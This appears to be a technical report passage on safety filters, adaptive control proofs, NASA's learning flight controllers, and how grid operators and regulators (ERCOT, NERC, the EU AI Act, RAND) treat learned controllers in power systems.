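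Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* that hard limits heavily restrict a learning controller's exploration, so they turn voltage and line limits into costs instead. Their controller learns more freely, but nothing guarantees that the actions it tries are safe.

Too much uncertainty can leave no safe action. If X on the one-node grid could be anything from 0.1 to 1, a deviation of 0.05 would require a correction of at least 0.10 in case X is 0.1 and at most 0.09 in case X is 1, and no correction meets both requirements. More precise measurements of X would solve this.

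A fault larger than the filter was designed for is harder to correct. Suppose such a fault raises the deviation to 0.20 while X is 0.5. Returning to the band in one step, allowing for disturbances, takes a correction of at least 0.32, but the inverter can supply only 0.2. The filter needs a rule for these cases, such as applying the largest correction available. This halves the deviation to 0.10 and allows a return to the band at the next step, but plants may have disconnected by then. Some filters plan several steps ahead and, if they find no new solution, continue with the last safe plan. That plan is reliable only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bounds.

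Like the stability designs in the previous section, a filter needs equipment with enough power. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped the inverters' power, the filters at two nodes required more than the cap allowed, and the frequency at one of those nodes fell below its limit.

### How a filter affects learning

Projection can keep the training algorithm from detecting mistakes. At a deviation of 0.04, proposals of 0.2 and 2 both become 0.16, so they receive the same reward and training does not favour the milder one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the filter's change, which is 0.04 for the milder proposal and 1.84 for the other. The gauge map avoids the problem because each network output leads to a different action.

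Krasowski and colleagues compared filters on a simulated pendulum and drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The filtered controllers never broke a safety limit, while the unfiltered ones did so during training, even after they had converged. On the drone, switching to a randomly chosen safe action worked better on average than projection or masking. When controllers were penalised during training each time the filter intervened, those using switching or projection received higher reward than the unfiltered average, so a filter need not reduce performance.

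A network may also come to depend on its filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers and tested them with the filter on and off. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm (PPO) with a switching filter, on the pendulum and on docking a simulated spacecraft:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
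| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Dependence on the filter varied with the task and even the random seed. The penalty made it less likely but did not rule it out. Across all the experiments, the controllers that most consistently performed well without a filter had been trained without one, with penalties for violations. A controller trained this way breaks limits while it learns, so the method isn't an option for learning on a live grid.

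The guarantee holds while the filter is working, even if the network has come to depend on it, because the filter's design requires no assumptions about the network. The dependence becomes dangerous if the filter fails or someone switches it off, as the household battery experiment showed when the researchers removed the islanding safeguard. Operators can guard against this by having the equipment return to droop control whenever the filter is out of service, so that the network never controls the equipment without the filter.

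## Controllers that go on learning in service: aircraft and generators

A safety filter lets a network keep learning on a live grid because the filter's checks don't depend on the network's weights. Adaptive control instead builds the guarantee into the rule that changes the weights. An adaptive controller adjusts its gains or weights while it runs the real system, usually in response to the difference between the system's actual and intended behaviour. It may never converge, because the system can keep changing. Much of the experience with such controllers comes from aviation, since an aircraft handles differently at different speeds and altitudes and can be damaged in flight.

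Most aircraft that need some adaptation use a simpler method, gain scheduling, as Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Engineers calculate and store a set of gains for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer selects the set that fits the current speed and altitude. On the one-node grid, the stored table could contain a gain of 2 for X = 0.5 and a gain of 1 for X = 1. Engineers can test every entry before the controller goes into service. But they cannot prepare an entry for every way a wing might break, so researchers want controllers that learn in flight.

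### The X-15 accident

The X-15, a NASA research aircraft that first flew in 1959, was one of the earliest aircraft with adaptive control. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, only one of the X-15s had an adaptive flight control system. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The accident killed the pilot, Michael J. Adams.

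In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the crash in a simulation that included a detailed model of the original controller. They also designed a replacement with a stability proof. In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) lists the crash under robustness, the ability to tolerate effects the designers left out of their model.

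A stability proof alone does not make an adaptive controller robust. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could become unstable if the system contained fast dynamics that the proofs had ignored.

### A bound that holds at every update

Take the one-node grid again, with an inverter that acts so often that its control is practically continuous. Let e be the voltage deviation in per cent of nominal. Passing clouds change the voltage at a rate of w·φ, where φ is the measured rate at which the sunshine changes and w is an unknown number that says how strongly the voltage responds. The controller keeps an estimate of w, written ŵ. It adjusts the reactive power to cancel the estimated effect of the clouds and to reduce the deviation at a rate of k·e. (In this section, k already includes the factor X.) The deviation then follows

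ė = −k·e + w̃ᵀφ

where ė is the rate of change of e, and w̃ = w − ŵ is the error in the estimate. With several weights and several measured signals, w̃ᵀφ is the sum of their products.

The controller learns by the update law

rate of change of ŵ = γ·φ·e

where γ, the adaptive gain, sets the speed of learning. If the voltage is too high while φ is positive, the controller has underestimated the effect of the sunshine, and the law raises the estimate.

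The stability proof uses the Lyapunov function

V = ½e² + |w̃|²/(2γ)

which adds the squared deviation to the squared error in the weights:

1. The first term changes at the rate e·ė = −k·e² + e·w̃ᵀφ.
2. The second term changes at the rate −e·w̃ᵀφ, because w̃ falls by exactly as much as ŵ rises.
3. The terms with w̃ᵀφ cancel, so V changes at the rate −k·e² and can never grow.

Engineers choose the update law precisely so that this cancellation happens.

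Suppose the deviation starts at zero, the weight error starts at 1, and γ is 25. V then starts at 1/50 = 0.02. Since ½e² can never exceed this starting value, e² is at most 0.04, and the deviation never exceeds 0.2 per cent of nominal voltage. Whenever the deviation starts at zero, the limit is the initial weight error divided by √γ. The limit is fairly tight in this example, because with k = 1 and a steady φ of 1, the deviation peaks at about 0.17 per cent.

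The bound holds through every update, whether or not the weights converge. Jacklin notes that two sensors on a wing may measure the same acceleration, so the second signal adds no information. Suppose two light sensors on the grid always give the same reading, the true weights are 1 and 0, and both estimates start at 0. The update law changes both estimates by the same amount, so they approach 0.5 and 0.5. Their sum is right, so the controller cancels the effect of the clouds perfectly, although both weights remain wrong.

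Learning can also stop early. If the sunshine is steady, φ is zero and the weights don't change. To find the true weights, the controller needs persistent excitation, a continuing supply of sufficiently varied signals. Adding a small test signal to the controller's commands can provide this, but Jacklin warns that it makes the control less accurate.

This result does not apply to the reinforcement-learning algorithms described earlier, because their updates follow an estimate of the total future cost, which does not ensure that the unwanted terms in V cancel. The adaptive law only has to reduce the present deviation, which makes the proof possible but also means the controller does not learn to plan ahead.

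### How the weights can drift

The proof assumed that the clouds were the only outside influence. If there is also an unmeasured disturbance d, the equation becomes ė = −k·e + w̃ᵀφ + d, and V changes at the rate −k·e² + e·d. This rate can be positive when the deviation is smaller than |d|/k, so the weights can grow while the voltage stays close to its target. Nguyen calls this parameter drift and shows a simulation in which the disturbance and the control action both stay bounded but a weight grows without limit.

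This happens, for example, in a controller that learns its own gain. Its learning input φ is the deviation itself, so the update law changes the gain at the rate γ·e², which is never negative, and the gain never falls. Without noise, the deviation dies out and the gain stops rising. But if sensor noise keeps the measured deviation at a typical (root-mean-square) value of 0.1 per cent, and γ = 25, the gain grows by 0.25 every second.

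If measurements also arrive a tenth of a second late, the loop becomes unstable once the total gain passes 15.7. (This is the limit of about 31 from the discussion of delays in voltage control, multiplied by X = 0.5.) Starting from 1, the gain reaches 15.7 in about a minute. The voltage then starts to swing, which increases e² and makes the gain rise faster.

Engineers have two common remedies. **Leakage** adds a term that constantly pulls the weights back towards zero:

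rate of change of ŵ = γ·(φ·e − σ·ŵ)

With σ = 0.005, the noise in the example can raise the learned part of the gain to at most 2. But leakage also pulls correct weights towards zero. In the cloud example, where w = 1 and φ is steady at 1, the deviation would settle at about 0.005 per cent instead of zero.

**Projection** keeps each weight within a range that the engineer knows to contain the true value. If w is between −1 and 1, the error in the estimate cannot exceed 2. V falls whenever |e| is greater than |d|/k, so it cannot rise above ½(d/k)² + 2²/(2γ). With a disturbance of at most 0.1, k = 1 and γ = 25, the deviation stays below √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41 per cent, however long the controller goes on learning.

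Nguyen writes that both methods make the controller more robust but less accurate at following commands, and that stability can still be a problem if the system changes substantially.

### Why fast learning is risky

The limit on the deviation shrinks as γ grows, which seems to favour the fastest possible learning. But fast learning also makes the loop more sensitive to delay. The table assumes k = 1 and a steady φ of 1. The first result is the limit proved for a loop without delay, and the second is the longest measurement delay at which the loop remains stable:

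| Adaptive gain γ | Limit on the deviation without delay (per cent) | Longest stable delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Without learning, the same loop would tolerate a delay of 1.57 seconds. At high γ, making learning four times as fast halves the limit on the deviation but cuts the tolerable delay to a quarter. An engineer who relied on the proof alone might choose a γ of 10,000, and a delay of 0.2 milliseconds would then make the loop unstable.

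Jacklin reports the same problem in flight control, where high adaptive gains often cause rapid oscillations, especially with noisy sensors. Formulas exist for the best gain, but engineers usually have to find a compromise by trial and error in detailed simulations.

### Extending the proof to a deep network

The derivation requires the unknown effect to be a weighted sum of known signals. A network meets this requirement if only its last layer learns. In a deep network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

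For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose both true weights are 1 and both estimates are 0.5. For an input of 1, the output should be 1 but is 0.25, an error of 0.75. The natural choice for φ is now the slope of the output with respect to each weight, which is 0.5 for both. Multiplying each slope by the error in its weight, also 0.5, and adding the results gives 0.5, which leaves 0.25 of the output error unexplained. If both estimates were 0.9, only 0.01 would be unexplained.

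In 2022, Omkar Patil, Warren Dixon and colleagues published update laws for every layer of a deep network, derived from a Lyapunov function, and a stability proof for the closed loop. In the proof, the remainder plays the same role as an outside disturbance. Projection bounds this remainder by keeping the weights in a limited range.

Such a proof avoids the difficulty with policy churn. An update may still change the network's output in situations the system is not currently in, but the bound covers the whole future run, so it also applies when those situations occur. The proof's weakness is that the remainder can be large in a network with many layers, and a bound on the deviation that allows for the largest possible remainder may be too loose for an operator to use.

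### Neural controllers that kept learning on a generator

Venayagamoorthy and Harley (1998) tried continual learning on an electric generator, without a proof of this kind, in *A Practical Continually Online Trained Artificial Neural Network Controller for a Turbogenerator*. They used a 3-kilowatt laboratory machine at the University of Natal in Durban. Relative to its size, most of its electrical characteristics match those of power-station generators of 30 to 1,000 megawatts.

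A generator normally has two conventional controllers. The automatic voltage regulator sets the current that magnetises the rotor, and the governor sets the flow of steam to the turbine. Venayagamoorthy and Harley replaced both with a neural network of 80 weights. A second network, the identifier, learned to predict the generator's voltage and speed. After some initial training, both networks went on learning at every 20-millisecond step:

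1. The program compares the identifier's prediction with the generator's actual response and updates the identifier.
2. It compares the identifier's prediction with a desired response that leads the voltage and speed back to their set points.
3. It traces the difference backwards through the identifier to find out how the controller's output should change.
4. It updates the controller's weights and sends the new output to the generator.

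The controller's weights could therefore change 50 times a second. Venayagamoorthy and Harley expected little drift, because the networks' inputs were deviations from the set points, and these are zero when the generator is running steadily. With noisy measurements, however, the inputs are never exactly zero.

The 1998 results for the controller came from simulation, and only the identifier had been tested on the laboratory machine. In *Experimental Studies with a Continually Online Trained Artificial Neural Network Controller*, Venayagamoorthy and Harley (1999) reported that their controller had controlled the laboratory generator in real time, both in steady operation and during sudden changes.

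In *Two Separate Continually Online-Trained Neurocontrollers for Excitation and Turbine Control* (Venayagamoorthy and Harley, 2002), they split the controller into two networks of 56 weights each. One controlled the magnetising current every 20 milliseconds and the other the steam every 100, since the heavy turbine responds more slowly. The published tests were simulations of the laboratory machine:

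| Test | Neural controllers compared with conventional ones |
|---|---|
| Voltage set point changed by 5 per cent | better |
| The same, with twice the line impedance | much better, because the conventional controllers' damping got worse |
| Short circuit lasting 50 milliseconds | better voltage, similar rotor angle |

Doubling the impedance represents the loss of one of two parallel lines. Venayagamoorthy and Harley had tuned the conventional controllers for the original line, so this test shows what continual learning can add when the grid changes. They attribute the result to continuous training.

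They also write that stability cannot be guaranteed in general for most neural controllers, particularly when the network is directly in the feedback loop. Their design ensures that the desired response is stable, but the generator follows it only if the identifier is accurate. On the one-node grid, a stable target would be to halve the deviation at every step. If the identifier estimated X as 0.1 instead of 0.5, the controller would calculate a correction of five times the deviation, which is the unstable gain of 5 from the first example. The identifier would learn from the resulting error, but only after the voltage had overshot nominal and ended up further from it than before.

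The experiments support continual learning on one small machine connected to a grid so strong that the machine could barely affect it. They did not test several learning controllers that influence one another, as inverters on the same street would.

*Comparison of Heuristic Dynamic Programming and Dual Heuristic Programming Adaptive Critics*, also by Venayagamoorthy, presents neural generator controllers that do not need continual online training, and lists avoiding the risk of instability as an advantage. These controllers also performed well when the grid's configuration changed, so at least some of the benefit does not depend on learning in service.

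### NASA's neural flight controller

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a neural network on a modified F-15 jet. As Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe, a conventional controller calculates how the control surfaces should move to carry out the pilot's command. The network learns during the flight and adds a correction based on the difference between the desired and actual motion. Engineers can imitate wing damage in a test flight by moving the aircraft's canards, which are small additional wings in front of the main ones.

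In a flight simulator, Gupta and colleagues made a canard fail at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound. They monitored the network with the Confidence Tool, software that calculates a range of uncertainty around the network's output. The range was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed again as the network adapted to the pilot's next commands.

In a separate computer model, the researchers varied the canard fault from a reversed response to one twice the normal strength. The network clearly reduced the initial jolt when the response was reversed, but made almost no difference at twice the normal strength, where the jolt was smaller to begin with. Even after full training, the network did not restore the damaged aircraft's original behaviour. Its pitch damping measured 0.63, compared with 1.1 for the undamaged aircraft, and the effective delay rose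 from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds.

Nguyen reports that in the mid-2000s the project encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. When the controller learns, it and the pilot adapt to each other, and a stability proof that leaves out the pilot does not cover this interaction.

### NASA's verification problem

NASA's researchers treated learning as the central problem of verification. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, calls for reliable methods to guarantee that learning converges, converges fast enough and remains stable. An aircraft may need useful results from learning within a few seconds.

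They give several reasons why convergence is hard to guarantee. A network often has more weights than the aircraft has independent ways of moving, so many sets of weights may look like solutions. The set the algorithm finds depends on its starting point, which engineers can't fix in advance if the pilot may switch learning on at any moment. Also, once the aircraft flies well, the control commands hardly change, and the algorithm may start to fit sensor noise, which can undo what it has learned.

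The bound derived above makes convergence less important, since it limits the deviation even if the weights are wrong. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that Lyapunov proofs can show that errors stay bounded, but write that the theory does not give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it. The size was easy to calculate for the one-node grid because the example specified the initial weight error, but after an accident in flight, nobody knows how far the weights are from suitable values.

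NASA and its partners developed several tools to supplement proofs:

- The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test runs simulations over combinations of inputs and settings and scores the results.
- RASCLE searches for instability more selectively, by changing conditions in the direction in which stability falls fastest.
- The Confidence Tool monitors the network in flight, and its output can serve as a signal to stop or restart learning.
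- A method used for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle, adds small movements to the control surfaces in flight and calculates from the response how close the system is to instability.

Jacklin and colleagues note two limits on what these tools can guarantee. The Confidence Tool cannot show whether the network has found the best solution or only a locally good one, and simulations cannot prove that no faults remain. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten parameters would take nearly ten million runs. Jacklin writes that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion. To support such a rate with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three billion random trials without a failure.

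### The certification gaps of 2008

By 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any learning flight controller for civil airspace. Jacklin compared such controllers with DO-178B, the standard that in practice governed the approval of flight software. Most of its requirements were no harder to meet than for ordinary software. The difficult ones concerned what the controller must do and how to test it:

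- **Requirements.** Engineers specify a conventional controller's safety margin as the change in gain or delay that the loop can tolerate. These measures lose their usual meaning when the gains keep changing.
- **Verification.** No accepted procedure could show that a controller would learn correctly and quickly enough.
- **Test cases.** The standard calls for tests and pass marks before anyone writes the software, while developers of adaptive controllers often tune them by trial and error.
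- **Redundancy.** The standard recommends that two differently built programs calculate the same result, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two learning controllers can disagree while both work properly, because they may take different paths to the same end.

Jacklin also thought it quite possible that Lyapunov proofs would never provide the assurance needed for certification, because they depend on a model of the aircraft that damage can make invalid, and because few engineers or officials can follow them. Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to play a large part in certification.

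Some developers argued that learning needs no special treatment. Jacklin and colleagues cite the argument that adaptive software is deterministic because it always behaves the same way given the same starting state and inputs. Jacklin accepts that a manufacturer could write the documents the standard requires. But with no approved example for comparison, officials would find it hard to judge whether the documents were adequate.

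Ten years later, Nguyen still listed five gaps: design requirements, stability proofs, standard simulations, in-flight monitoring and a certification plan. The FAA had not yet certified any adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace.

### Fixed and learning models in aviation rules

Learning in service conflicts with a basic assumption of aircraft certification, which is that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes this assumption, as does *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy.

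In principle, a controller could keep learning in service and still meet a requirement for verification beforehand. Before the controller goes into service, engineers could specify and verify the update law, the permitted range of the weights and the resulting limit on the deviation. They would then know a limit on the controller's behaviour without knowing its future weights. Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how existing software rules apply to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific system.

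More recent regulatory documents separate the two cases explicitly. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained beforehand and left online learning for later. Like a table of scheduled gains, a deep network with frozen weights stays fixed in operation, though the network is much harder to interpret. The F-15's small network is "learning" AI because its weights change in flight.

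## What grid operators and regulators let learned controllers do

For a grid operator, whether a model is still learning often matters less than what it may do by itself. On the one-node grid, a network could have any of four degrees of authority:

| Authority | What the network does | What stands between a mistake and the voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | predicts that the voltage will be 4 per cent too high at noon | whoever uses the forecast |
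| Advice | suggests a correction of 0.08 | an operator who can reject it |
| Control behind limits | makes the correction itself, within a permitted range | a safety filter or the network's design |
| Unsupervised control | makes any correction it calculates | nothing |

The uses that American grid operators describe are mostly forecasting and advice.

### Forecasting and fault detection

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90 per cent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools, one for how much energy the grid's batteries hold and one for how much power large flexible customers will draw. Every hour, both tools forecast the next two hours, the next day and the next week. They average the forecasts of seven conventional machine-learning methods, such as decision trees, and a deep network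 adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

A forecast affects the grid only when someone acts on it, and the operator soon learns whether it was right, so even an opaque model can build up a record that people can check. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, cites a study in which machine-learning forecasts combined with live sensor data reduced imbalances between supply and demand by up to 30 per cent.

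ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors come from wrong input data, and the current rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months.

A model used only for detection can still lead directly to action. Stewart and colleagues describe wildfire monitoring in regions such as California, where a model classifies sensor readings to detect dangerous conditions near power lines. A high-risk result can trigger a response such as switching off the line, so a false alarm could cut off customers.

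### Advice to operators and engineers

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, is testing an AI assistant for managing outages. Without it, operators read through large amounts of data and written outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. MISO, another American grid operator, announced a partnership to use Microsoft's AI in running its markets and planning its system, according to RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page (2026). PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, is more cautious, writing in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has great potential but will take time to fully realise it.

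*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents several assistants from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. One, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about grid alarms, and its latest version also suggests basic actions. Another, Raphson, carries out planning studies. It drafts a plan for an engineer to approve, runs the simulations with a group of AI agents, and returns the results for review. None of the tools in the webinar operates grid equipment.

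Raphson also stores lessons from earlier sessions, including new ways of carrying out a task. Its behaviour can therefore change while the weights of its language model stay fixed. A company that recorded only the weights when approving it would miss such changes.

Human review works only if the reviewer has time and understands the problem. No operator could approve each action of an inverter that acts thousands of times a second. Stewart and colleagues also warn that reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on. An operator who no longer understands the grid may approve bad advice.

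### Control of equipment

Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation by AI. Their main example of successful closed-loop use is Entergy Louisiana, which analyses smart-meter data to predict when transformers are close to failure. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. But Stewart and colleagues describe both predicting failures, so that crews can replace transformers, and automatically rerouting power, without saying how many outages each prevented. The case therefore provides little evidence about learned control.

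More equipment may soon be able to run such models. The meter manufacturer Itron is adding graphics processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Stewart and colleagues list voltage optimisation among the potential uses.

Learned control is easier to justify in buildings, where a mistake may only make a room too warm. Most training on real equipment has taken place there. The research organisation RAND modelled one very cold week in Europe. In its model, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results suggest an operator could get much of the benefit without letting a neural network control voltage or frequency.

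Stewart and colleagues propose deciding how much to automate a task by how serious a mistake would be. Customer energy reports can be highly automated, but systems that disconnect equipment to protect it may need a conventional fallback and manual control. They also describe hybrid designs in which a network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it. This check is a safety filter of the kind discussed earlier, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works.

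Research on learned control does not yet fit this principle well. Su and colleagues list 17 studies of voltage control, 12 of which treat the constraints as hard. In stability control, which includes frequency control and emergency load shedding, only 7 of 16 studies do so. Most of the other nine use penalties or limits on average violations, although a single mistake in these tasks could contribute to a blackout.

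### What operators say about opacity and changing models

ERCOT writes that adoption of AI has been slow partly because AI models are hard to interpret and explain. It expects explanation methods such as SHAP to be crucial. These methods can help a person decide whether to trust a forecast, but approving a controller is harder because the methods do not show whether the control loop is stable.

ERCOT's plans do not depend on solving that harder problem. Its list of techniques for the power industry includes reinforcement learning for voltage and frequency control, but its table of potential applications at ERCOT covers forecasts, detection of unusual data, estimates of which power plants will be built, and faster calculations. An operator can check all of these results before acting on them.

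An opinion article in RTO Insider objects that AI could bring random behaviour into systems designed to be deterministic. This is a reasonable concern about language models, whose output is usually partly random, but a neural network that controls voltage can be deterministic once its weights are fixed and still be hard to predict.

ERCOT also expects to keep tuning its models because the grid is changing, sometimes very quickly. Engineers can check a new version of a forecasting model by running it alongside the old one and comparing their errors. If the model is a controller, they also have to test the new version in the closed loop, where small differences can grow.

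### Rules in North America

Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector and do not expect standards to keep pace with adoption. Smaller utilities are less regulated than large ones and have been quick to adopt cloud services, and probably AI. They often buy finished products and have little power to make suppliers change them. A small utility could therefore install a learned controller sooner than a large utility would, but be less able to examine it.

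The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the main transmission grid. According to a blog post on Energy Central, almost all of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate the rise of generative AI and neither permit nor forbid AI, but utilities still aren't free to use it anywhere they like, because it can create new risks in systems that monitor or control the grid. The standards can also restrict AI indirectly. ERCOT notes that some of their definitions may need revision before it can properly use cloud computing for protected systems, which limits the computing power available for training models.

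In July 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered new standards for the risks that computational loads pose to the grid. Its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gives NERC until 31 December 2026 to address these risks. The order treats computing facilities as customers whose demand can change suddenly, and does not deal with learned controllers.

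RAND recommends that regulators create "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before using it on the grid. It also recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI, which would at least show regulators how much authority companies are giving to models.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers of such a system must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret and use the output properly, but it does not ban opaque neural networks.

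It is unclear which grid controllers count as safety components. The Act's introductory text describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A neural network that sheds load in an emergency seems to fit. One that regulates voltage all day is harder to classify, because the grid might not work without it. A demand forecast is probably not a safety component.

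The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to continue learning in service. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. But changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's future inputs.

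This exception suits a guarantee that holds after every update; one that holds only after training converges would not be enough. For the one-node grid, a provider could document that training may set the network's slope anywhere between 1 and 3, and prove that the loop is stable throughout this range.

Under the Act as adopted, these high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

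### Do conventional controllers meet the same standard?

Existing grids also fail the standard used to argue against learning controllers, which is that someone must be able to state beforehand how a controller will behave in all permitted conditions. Nobody can predict how a human operator will react to every combination of alarms. Conventional software can make mistakes that go unnoticed for months, as happened with ERCOT's price errors. Droop control is unstable if its gain is too high.

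One reply is that engineers know how conventional controllers fail. They can calculate the gain at which droop control becomes unstable and stay below it, whereas an unrestricted network such as Cui's can turn out to be unstable without warning during training. That is a good reason to reject a network nobody has checked, but not one with a proven limit on its slopes.

Human operators and learned controllers also differ in accountability. Investigators can ask a human operator to explain a decision, and the company can retrain that person. RAND warns that when AI makes a harmful decision, there may be no way to understand why or how to fix the problem. But engineers can exactly reproduce a fixed network's decision, unlike a person's, if they have recorded its inputs. If the network learns online, they also need a record of its weights at the time. Reproducing the decision lets engineers test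 what the network would have done under slightly different conditions, though it doesn't explain the decision.

Copies of the same network can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that 100 inverters each have a 1 per cent chance of responding wrongly to a disturbance. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more respond wrongly is less than one in ten million. If the inverters all run the same network and receive similar measurements, the chance that they all respond wrongly could be close to 1 per cent. Identical droop controllers with a bad setting have this problem too, but engineers can check that setting in advance.

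These replies justify asking for evidence about a network, but not a separate standard for networks. An operator could require every automatic controller on the one-node grid to make the deviation shrink at every step, for any X between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Droop control with a gain of 3 | passes |
| Droop control with a gain of 4 | fails, because at X = 0.6 the deviation grows by 40 per cent per step |
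| Network whose slopes always stay between 0.1 and 3 | passes, including after every update |
| Unrestricted network | unknown until someone verifies it, and again after each update that changes its actions |

Some conventional controllers fail this test, and some learning ones pass it. It also requires less than the original premise, because the operator needs only a limit on what the loop can do, not a prediction of every action. People could not pass it, but they act more slowly than inverters, and automatic protection limits the damage they can do.

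The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore doesn't cover a droop curve written by an engineer, but it could cover a neural network that had learned the same curve, even though both would have the same effect on the grid.

### RAND's simulations of a grid with many AI users

A grid with many AI systems may not work well even if each system does. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, using an existing game-theory model of a grid. The paper's "operators" are companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers, not the control rooms that run the grid.

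Each round of the simulation works like this:

1. Communication failures cut off some companies at random.
2. The program picks one company at random. If it is still connected, it may change how much power it generates or uses.
3. The company chooses among the available amounts at random, with a much higher probability for those that bring it a better result.

Every company's result includes a penalty for any mismatch between total generation and total consumption. One company's large mistake therefore hurts all the others.

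Tapia and colleagues assumed that companies with AI could consider every possible amount, while those without it considered only amounts close to their current one. They tested five levels of AI use, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI users among the generating companies and the same number among the buyers. For each level, they ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds.

With one or three AI users of each type, the total benefit rose and stayed high. With ten or twelve, it rose faster at first, but more simulations then dropped to a much worse level. The paper is inconsistent about whether six of each was already too many. In runs of the original model, in which every company has the full choice, no simulation that reached the worse level returned to the best one.

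The cause was the occasional bad choice. The next company can usually correct a mistake by a company limited to small changes, but a company with the full range of choices can make a mistake too large for the others to offset. Suppose a grid has 24 companies that take turns, one per round, and each AI user makes such a mistake on average once in 1,000 of its own turns. The chance of at least one large mistake in 1,000 rounds is about 8 per cent if two companies use AI, and about 63 per cent if all 24 do.

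According to RAND's own summary, the result arose because companies without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. In the working paper, however, those companies had a stabilising effect because their limited choices kept their mistakes small.

Limiting the AI users to small changes prevented the drop but left a larger shortfall than in simulations without the limit. If the shortfall at the worse level counts as 100, simulations with one or three unrestricted AI users of each type ended with an average shortfall of less than 0.4. When everyone was limited to small changes, it was about 22. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better. An overcautious safety filter also worsens performance.

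The study is weak evidence about learned controllers. Its AI users do not learn and contain no neural networks, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the original model. They tested three other advantages of AI (acting more often, losing communication less often, and choosing the best option more reliably), and none caused the drop. But they changed only one advantage at a time, so they did not test AI users that have a wide choice and also make fewer mistakes. The simulated companies make their mistakes independently, so the model leaves out the risk that many copies of one network fail together.

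Tapia and colleagues describe their findings as suggestive. They recommend human oversight, limits on the actions AI can take, or restricting AI to less critical positions.

### Obstacles that a readable network would still face

ERCOT lists eight barriers to using machine learning, including cost, staff with little training in it, computing infrastructure and security. Opacity is not listed separately. ERCOT says its top priority should be the quality of its data, much of which is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. Even a fully interpretable network would give wrong results if it were trained on wrong data, although people might find the mistake sooner.

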